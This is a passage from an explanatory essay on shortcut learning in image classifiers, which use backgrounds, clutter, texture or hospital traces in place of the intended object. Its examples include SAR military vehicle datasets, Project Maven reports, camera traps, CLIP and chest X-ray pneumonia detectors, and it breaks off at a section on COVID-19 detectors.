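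For more than 25 years, researchers have measured progress on such images with MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public dataset of ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank. In the standard test, a network trains on images from a radar looking down at 17° below the horizontal, then labels images from 15°. The best networks get about 99% of them right. MSTAR is the closest documented parallel to the tank story because the vehicles are military, the scores are nearly perfect, and the background reveals which vehicle is shown.

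*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts how researchers discovered that classifiers were using the background clutter in MSTAR images to identify vehicles. Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified the right vehicle more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. That same year, Heiligers and Huizing made heatmaps for a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles.

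When Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from images given to a trained network, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Masking the vehicle instead reduced it to 27%. Some of each drop may have come from the masking itself, because a network can behave oddly on images with blank areas if its training images had none. Even so, the clutter clearly mattered almost as much as the vehicle to that network's accuracy.

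Despite the earlier warnings, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, described the influence of the background as "previously overlooked". They masked all but the centre of each MSTAR image and found that two standard networks became less accurate as more of the background remained visible.

### How much clutter contributes

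Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the influence of clutter with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins the game, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

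Li and colleagues treat three regions of the image as the players: the target T (the vehicle), the shadow S and the clutter C. The payoff v is the network's score for the correct vehicle when only some regions are present and faint random noise fills the others. The value of the clutter is then

φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C, T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C, S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C, T, S) − v(T, S)]

The fractions come from counting the six possible orders. Clutter joins first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after the target and once after the shadow. A region can therefore have a high value because it raises the score on its own or when added to other regions.

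Clutter's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks, and it was larger than the vehicle's share in four of them. It was highest in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional design, where clutter contributed 49.7%, the vehicle 27.4% and the shadow 23.0%. This network also had the best test accuracy of the eight, 98.2%. In the smallest network, the vehicle had a negative value for four of the ten types, meaning its presence lowered the score for the right answer on average.

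One reason networks rely on clutter, the radar echo from the ground, is its contrast with the vehicle. Li and colleagues divided the average brightness of the vehicle by that of the clutter. They found that this ratio varied between vehicle types but followed much the same pattern in the training and test images, so a network can use it to help identify the vehicle. The field was flat grassland, but they note that the height, density and water content of the vegetation all affect the echo. When they rescaled the clutter so that the ratio varied at random within the same narrow range for every type, clutter contributed a smaller share to the networks' decisions. Networks with many parameters still relied on it, and Li and colleagues conclude that these networks were also using its texture.

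The exact shares depend on what fills the missing regions, and Li and colleagues treat this choice as essential to the method. Because the payoff is a score rather than a count of right answers, a network might lose the clutter's contribution and still name the correct vehicle by a smaller margin. Finding out how many answers depend on the background requires removing part of the image and counting the right answers.

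### Removing the vehicle

Shaya did this with a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, and two datasets, MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. ATRNet-STAR is newer and has about 97,000 images of 40 civilian vehicles in five different scenes. Its makers had contrasted it with MSTAR's single grass field and what they called the "pseudo-correlation" between vehicles and background.

Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with a blank square over the vehicle, and on images with everything outside such a square blanked out. Each network was tested on images masked in the same way as its training images, so the masking introduced nothing unfamiliar at test time. The table gives averages over three training runs. For the last two rows, the networks were trained only on ATRNet-STAR's two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The new scenes are a factory, an urban area and woodland.

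| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same two scenes as in training | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR images with the vehicle removed, a blank square covers the central 96 × 96 pixels of a 128 × 128 image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network can identify the vehicle correctly from that frame alone nearly three times in four. Accuracy was almost the same, 74.9%, with a smaller square of 64 × 64 pixels, so the information is spread through the ground clutter and is not just a trace of the vehicle at the edge of the square. A small network without pretraining scored 61.8% from the frame, compared with 80.6% on whole images.

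Shaya took several of the precautions on Gwern's list. Shaya used ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network already trained on a large collection of photographs, adjusted the contrast of each image separately, and trained on flipped and shifted copies. The network still learned to use the ground in the images.

The percentages for the two masked versions measure how much each part of the image reveals about the vehicle type. They come from different networks, so they are not shares of a total. A network trained on whole MSTAR images could in principle reach 99.1% from the vehicle alone, so the 73.3% does not prove that it uses the background. The Shapley values are better evidence that it does, because Li and colleagues measured them in networks trained on whole images.

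It is not clear why the ground differs from one vehicle type to another. The details of the MSTAR collection that might explain it are not public. Each vehicle may have stood on its own patch of grass. ATRNet-STAR's standard test splits the images at random, and Shaya points out that images of one vehicle taken from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A test image may therefore have a close match in the training set that shows the same piece of ground.

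Part of a vehicle's radar shadow may also lie outside the blank square. On flat ground, with the radar looking down at 15°, the shadow is about 3.7 times as long as the vehicle is high. Shaya tested a different possible leak, the position of the square, by training a network that saw only which pixels were blank. The network scored just 5.2% on the random split, but this test does not rule out an effect from shadows. Shadows probably explain little of the MSTAR result, because accuracy hardly changed as the square grew, but they may have raised the ATRNet-STAR figure somewhat.

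### New scenes and new angles

Tests on new scenes give the most direct evidence that networks trained on whole images use the background. Such a network scored 22.8% on new scenes, while one that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 30.8%. The second network did better in all three scenes, by margins ranging from about 4 points in woodland to nearly 9 at the factory. If the first network had ignored the background, hiding most of it should have made little difference. A network that saw only the background fell from 75.6% to 6.9% on new scenes, so what it had learned about the ground was almost useless elsewhere.

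But the background accounts for only a small part of the measured drop in accuracy, which was 74 points on whole images and still 64 on the vehicle alone. Shaya does not establish what caused the rest. Ground left in the vehicle-only images may have contributed. The visible square was 80 × 80 pixels, while the median box around a vehicle was 45 × 45, so about two-thirds of a typical square was not vehicle. A tighter mask might recover more accuracy, or it might show that the vehicles themselves produce different radar images in a new place.

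Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X to see whether a network that had trained on more radar images would do better. SARATR-X is a foundation model for radar, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and then adapted to particular tasks. It had learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in parts that its developers had hidden. On whole images from familiar conditions, it did about as well as ConvNeXt-Small. With the vehicle removed, it did better than ConvNeXt-Small, scoring 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on the random split of ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes, it scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone.

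Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, and suggests that learning to fill in hidden patches may have taught it a lot about terrain. Its higher scores without the vehicle show only that it can extract more information from the ground. The results from new scenes test reliance more directly. Hiding the background in those scenes raised accuracy by 9.3 points for SARATR-X and 8.0 for ConvNeXt-Small, a small difference. Shaya also tested only one radar foundation model, with one way of adapting it. The safer conclusion is that pretraining on radar images did not remove the shortcut.

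A network can also fail for reasons other than the background. In a second experiment, Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some depression angles (the angle at which the radar looks down) and tested them at others, always with 230 images per vehicle type. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. The length of the shadow and the parts of the vehicle that return the strongest echo both change with the angle, so even a network that relied only on the vehicle might not recognise it.

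The third experiment shows how a gap in the training data can create a new shortcut. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had training images at two angles, and the other ten had them at only one. Shaya tested the networks at the angle where those ten were missing. When the two angles were 45° apart, accuracy on the ten types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle. The networks assigned 89.5% of the images of the ten types to one of the other thirty, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing. They seem to have learned that an image with the general look of the test angle must show one of the thirty types they had seen at that angle.

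A user would have little warning in such a case, because accuracy on the 30 well-covered types at that angle was still 69%. The networks also could not answer "unknown", since they had to choose one of the 40 labels.

### Reports from the field

Public evidence about military systems is much thinner. The most quoted case comes from Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included in its December news roundup. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view, then several missiles in data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but 90% confident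 in its answers, and he blamed the training data.

The sensor, the number of missiles and the angle all changed at once, and Simpson did not say which of them caused the failure. Shaya's results show that a change of angle alone can greatly worsen performance. Simpson described a failure under distribution shift, made worse by false confidence. He did not name any incidental feature the program relied on, so his account does not identify a shortcut.

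This story has also started to change as people retell it. In 2026, Air Force Times wrote that the system had scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One had described a test of an experimental program.

The other common example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has since grown into a targeting system that combines many sources of data. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data from the same Bloomberg report, adds that Maven's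 rate dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

Accounts of the cause differ. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* explains that Maven's training data came disproportionately from deserts and that its success rate drops in other environments. But Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, reports the drop below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Airwars also mentions snow, dense foliage and decoys as problems.

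These figures don't show that the classifier uses a shortcut either. Cloud and dust can hide a vehicle from a classifier that uses the intended rule, as the trees did in the invented tank example. Comparing the classifier with analysts looking at the same images in the same weather would help to show whether the cause is a shortcut or poor visibility, but the published figure for analysts isn't broken down by weather. Camouflage raises the same difficulty. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

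In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the autonomous drones the US is developing. She says Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a destroyer, though, after being retrained on large amounts of data about Chinese ships. She attributes part of the problem with the drones to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so poor recognition may not be the main cause.

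Manson also describes a failure that the military repaired. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, had the algorithms retrained overnight, and used the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv as training material. The software then began to find Russian equipment. But retraining on local images would have helped whether the earlier network had relied on desert backgrounds or had simply seen too few tanks.

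## Backgrounds and textures in photographs

Radar images of ten vehicles on one field of grass may make shortcuts unusually easy to learn. Large photograph collections such as ImageNet contain pictures taken by many people in many places, so a classifier cannot infer the label from one particular patch of ground. If classifiers relied on shortcuts only when their training images were as uniform as MSTAR's, the second premise of the argument would hold for some military datasets but not for classifiers in general.

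### Wildlife cameras in new places

Biologists monitor animals with camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, and each location has its own mix of species, so a classifier can improve its guesses by recognising the place. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how well classifiers perform at locations they were not trained on.

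In "Recognition in Terra Incognita" (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a convolutional network on images from ten cameras, then tested it on images the same cameras took on other days and on images from nine cameras not used in training. Because all the cameras were in one region, the animals were much the same from camera to camera, while the backgrounds differed.

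The network mislabelled 19.1% of the images from familiar locations and 41.0% of those from new ones. More pictures from the familiar locations would not have helped much. In a version of the experiment with cropped images, using all the training data instead of a quarter of it raised accuracy at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

Testing at new locations revealed this failure without anyone having to suspect a particular cue, but it did not identify the cause, because a new camera changes the lighting and viewing angle as well as the scenery. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested a network on images cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1% at old locations and 19.6% at new ones. The gap nearly halved, from 22.0 percentage points to 11.4, which suggests that scenery caused part of the failure, although cropping also makes the task easier by enlarging the animal. The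 error rate on cropped images was still more than twice as high at new locations.

Models were better at finding animals in pictures from new locations than at naming them. The average precision of two detectors fell only from about 77% at familiar locations to 71% at new ones, and the difference nearly vanished when the detectors could use all the pictures taken in a burst after one trigger. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed a remedy based on this result in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. They used a general detector to find the animals, then trained a classifier on a smaller set of labelled local images to name them. They attributed poor results in new regions to unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds. Researchers still use the 2018 images as a test, for example in *WildIng* (2026), a study of wildlife recognition across geographical regions.

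### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. In one test set, each object's new background came from another picture of the same class, and in a second it came from a picture of a random class. Both sets contain the same rough edges and other traces of pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a misleading background:

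background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Its background gap is the difference between the last two scores, 6.0 points. The other 13.9 points of the fall came from the pasting or other side effects of the swap, which an experimenter without the same-class set might have blamed on the background. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet-trained networks, and from 13 to 22 points across networks trained only on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why it was larger for the second group.

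As a background-only control, they also trained networks on pictures with the object covered up. These networks labelled 40–50% of such pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the size of the covered area, which is a clue to the size of the object. Shaya obtained a much higher 73% from the ground alone in MSTAR.

Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, since one such background is enough for an object to count, and it matters most where an opponent can choose the background. The average effect was much smaller. In the original pictures, the background rarely caused a mistake that the network would not have made with the object alone. It helped more often, and for about 35% of the pictures the network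 needed the background to answer correctly.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also made fewer errors due to misleading backgrounds when the object was present. Training on objects with random backgrounds removed most of the reliance on backgrounds but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, refined this design by grading how badly the background fits. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights uᵢ for each class i, and two classes with similar lists depend on similar visual features. The distance between classes i and j is then

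d(i, j) = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where the cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. They standardised and averaged these distances over ten networks, then pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds whose original objects they had removed. Accuracy fell as the distance between the pasted object and the original one grew, in all 35 models they tested. The fall from the best-matched pairs to the worst-matched was about 9 to 19 points.

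Six representative models, choosing from 1,000 labels, still named the object 13.3% of the time after it had been removed from the picture. This figure may be somewhat too high because Bersch and colleagues used a neural network to fill the hole. Xiao and colleagues had avoided that technique because such a network might learn, for instance, to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. People supervised the filling, which should have limited the problem.

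On a minority of backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance instead of falling. The curve also had a different shape when the experimenters measured distance using a dictionary-like hierarchy of words. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines information from them, gave some wrong answers even though many patches pointed to the correct object. A simple method for re-ranking the answers recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy on the images used to develop it. In those cases the network had detected the object but had given it too little weight.

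### Shape against texture

Unlike a background, texture is often part of the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by texture or by shape. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to produce images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50's top prediction for that image was "Indian elephant".

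They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 categories and showed them to people and to four networks. The shape bias counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the share of answers that match an image's shape, among those that match either its shape or its texture. If a network sees images with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture and answers "cat" 20 times, "elephant" 60 times and something else 20 times, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. These percentages leave out many answers because many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

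One reason for the result is that a network can do well on ImageNet without learning much about overall shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the right label in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture would not help identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81% and was more robust to most kinds of image distortion, though not to blurring. The same design can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on the training data.

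In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the cue-conflict test on three grounds. The "texture" in the images also carried colour and pieces of outline, so an answer of "elephant" might not have come from texture. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence from the whole picture. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have prompted them to think about shape.

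Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary pictures. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid destroys the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each scored on the unaltered pictures.

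| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was weak but only 28% when small pieces of the image were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like a preference for texture in the earlier experiment.

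The two experiments measure different things, however. A cue-conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two disagree, while a suppression test shows how much its accuracy depends on one cue when the others are still present. Suppose a network uses texture whenever it can and otherwise falls back on shape. Its shape bias would be zero, but if shape alone were enough to identify the pictures, weakening the texture would not lower its accuracy, and the suppression test would suggest that it did not need texture.

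The treatments also differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, while 6 × 6 shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape signal. Part of the larger drop in accuracy after shuffling may reflect the harsher treatment or the false edges that shuffling creates. The basic ResNet-50 also lost far more accuracy than people did when texture was weakened, as it did under every other alteration. The evidence undermines the claim that convolutional networks ignore shape, but it does not show that they use texture no more than people do.

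Better training, with no change in design, more than doubled the share of its accuracy that ResNet-50 kept under fine shuffling, and CLIP came close to the human figures in every column. But these results come from everyday photographs. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, weakening the texture substantially reduced its accuracy, perhaps because many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas, are largely defined by texture.

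Texture, like surgical ink on a mole, is a shortcut only for some tasks. Skin texture is good evidence of an elephant in a wildlife photograph, but not in a test that includes line drawings or toys. Texture is also weaker evidence for objects that people can repaint or cover.

### CLIP and animal backgrounds

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million images with captions. It has one network for images and another for text, trained to produce similar outputs for an image and its own caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and picks the one that matches best. CLIP needs no training images from the user's collection, so it can't learn that collection's quirks. But photographs on the web have regularities too, and most polar bears in them are probably on snow.

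Early results suggested that more training data would reduce the problem without removing it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs that contained a misleading feature but not the object that usually accompanies it. These features heavily influenced classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on images of birds pasted onto matching and conflicting backgrounds. CLIP correctly labelled 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, compared with 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water.

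Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from unaltered photographs. They gathered animal photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and ran one CLIP model on them. They kept 45 kinds of animal for which that model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they used photographs with the model's best background as the easy set and those with its worst as the hard set. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. The table shows results for some of the other models they tested.

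| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (larger) | 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 (largest) | 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Over 1 billion pairs, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
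| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Training the smallest model tested on five times as much data made almost no difference. A larger network and cleaner data each helped considerably, and the best models lost less than half as much accuracy as the worst. Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet classifiers tended to lose less accuracy than CLIP models. This comparison is unfair to CLIP because they deliberately selected the animals and backgrounds that gave one CLIP model trouble, reasoning that earlier tests had targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers.

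A drop in accuracy on the hard photographs does not prove that the background caused it, since an animal may also stand differently or appear smaller in an unusual place. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used heatmaps to sort a CLIP model's mistakes on CounterAnimal by the part of the image that influenced the answer. The model got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of these mistakes, respectively, were attributed to the background. By this count, the background explains about 1.4 of the 14.5 extra mistakes per hundred photographs. In most of its mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

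Heatmaps probably understate the role of the background, because they can highlight mostly the animal even when the scenery determines which of two similar species the model picks. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing model may have altered the objects too, so the average could overstate the background's effect.

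*From What to How* (2025) inspected CLIP's internal components for ones that contributed unexpectedly to a label. It reports more than 220 failures, including some involving misleading visual cues, text within the picture and words with two meanings, such as "crane". CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than simpler classifiers did, and larger versions did better still, but CLIP was much worse at handling ambiguous words and text in images.

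When a classifier relies on the background, removing the background can work very well. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used existing segmentation models to cut a picture into separate objects and then classified the relevant one on its own. This brought accuracy to 100% on one background test and close to that on two others, including Xiao and colleagues' random backgrounds. Choosing the relevant object is difficult, however, and one of their two methods for doing so uses the correct label, which nobody has when the classifier is in use.

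### Models that answer questions about pictures

Multimodal language models accept both images and text, and answer in words. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search for misleading cues in them. For each object, GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear alongside it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. A separate detector then ranks real photographs by how clearly each cue appears in them. The experimenters ask the model whether it sees the object, using three wordings, and compare its answers on the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking:

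recognition gap = P("yes" | object and cue present) − P("yes" | object present, cue absent)

They repeat this with photographs that do not contain the object, to see whether the cue still makes the model predict the object. Nobody has to suspect the cue in advance, but the method can find only cues that GPT-4 proposes and the detector can locate. The method filters out suggestions such as sunlight, so it would have missed the cue in the tank story.

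Hosseini and colleagues found that recognition fell by an average of 6 to 20 percentage points across five models and three photograph collections when the strongest cue for each object was absent. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects with the cue and 67.6% without it. The cues also caused false reports. In a set of ImageNet pictures without the object, GPT-4o-mini reported it 5.2% of the time with the cue present and 0.2% with it absent. These averages describe the worst cues found rather than typical ones, because the researchers kept the cue with the largest gap for each object. A comparison with random rankings indicated that the gaps did not arise only from selecting the largest ones.

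The newest model in the study, Qwen3.5-9B from February 2026, had mixed results compared with the older Qwen2-VL. On COCO, it recognised more objects without the cue (86.4% against 80.1%) and made half as many false reports when the cue was present. On the ImageNet pictures, it did worse on both measures. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank models, but both models still depended on context.

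Telling Qwen2-VL which cue was most misleading cut its false reports from 9.5% to 4.8% when the cue was present, but also made the model slightly worse at recognising objects without the cue. Simple classifiers trained on the output of an image encoder, the part of such a model that processes the picture, showed a gap similar in size to Qwen2-VL's. At least some of the reliance on the cue therefore arises before the language part of the model is involved, so rewording the instructions cannot remove it.

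These tests leave out the strongest current models. Qwen3.5-9B is small, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the CLIP models that Bersch and colleagues included in their 2026 experiment are even older. The improvements from larger networks and cleaner data give some reason to expect smaller gaps in the best systems.

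## Scanners, hospital marks and camera traces

A person can see that the grass in a photograph of a polar bear might mislead a classifier. Images also carry traces of the equipment and software that produced them, such as sensor noise or a hospital's file compression, which few people would notice or think to test for. The best evidence that classifiers use these traces comes from medicine, where hospitals often record which machine took each image.

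### Pneumonia at three institutions

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Of these, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on held-out images from all three institutions.

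They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be misleading because a network that never diagnosed pneumonia would be right about 99% of the Indiana images.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
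|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one of the two large institutions did clearly worse at the other. Their drops in performance in Indiana were small enough to be due to chance, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test there could easily have missed a real drop.

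The network in the bottom row, trained on both collections, scored 0.931 when tested on both together, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. Networks trained at a single institution did about as well on that institution's images, so pooling the data hardly improved the network's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones within either institution. The high score came from comparisons between a patient at one institution and a patient at the other.

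### How the hospital predicts the disease

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A network can use this difference to predict pneumonia if it can identify an image's source. When Zech and colleagues trained a network only to identify the source, it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images.

Before anyone looks at the lungs, the odds of pneumonia are about 0.52 to 1 for an image from Mount Sinai and 0.012 to 1 for one from NIH. Bayes' rule then combines these odds with the medical evidence:

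odds after seeing the lungs = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the lungs

A feature of an X-ray is stronger evidence of pneumonia the more times as common it is in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Suppose a faint shadow is five times as common. Because pneumonia is more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH images, that shadow means a 72% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 6% chance at NIH. A network trained to give accurate probabilities on the pooled images will learn to give the same shadow very different scores at the two hospitals.

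The hospital is such a strong cue that it gives a good AUC without any medical evidence. Let s be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and h the share of the other images that do. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and treats images from the same place as tied, has

AUC = ½(1 + s − h)

In the full collections, s is 0.915 and h is 0.201, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on the test images and got 0.861. None of their networks did as well at telling patients apart within a single institution.

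Like a surgeon's ink mark, the hospital is real evidence as long as local conditions stay the same. It becomes a shortcut if the task is to read the lungs, or if the network is used at a hospital it has not seen. The network trained on both collections scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below its held-out score of 0.931. It still scored higher there than either of the other networks, so pooling the data may have helped, but the held-out score greatly overstated how well the network could do elsewhere.

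To test whether prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. With equal prevalence at both, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. With the imbalance reversed, the scores were 0.849 and 0.683. The Indiana figures have wide margins of error, but the rise in the held-out scores is too large to be due to chance.

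The difference in prevalence came partly from the patients' health and partly from labelling. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, but the hospital's labels also counted cases where a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A network can exploit a difference in labelling as easily as a difference in health.

Collecting all the data at one hospital does not remove the problem either. A network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one scanner's files had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

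Some of the marks were easy to see, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. But covering the token would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough for the network to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in image processing or compression could explain this.

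### COVID-19 detectors

The gap in prevalence is widest when every sick patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another. Then s = 1 and h = 0, so the source alone gives a perfect AUC, and the data contain no exceptions from which a network could learn to ignore the source. An army would introduce the same flaw if it photographed its own vehicles from the ground and enemy vehicles from drones.

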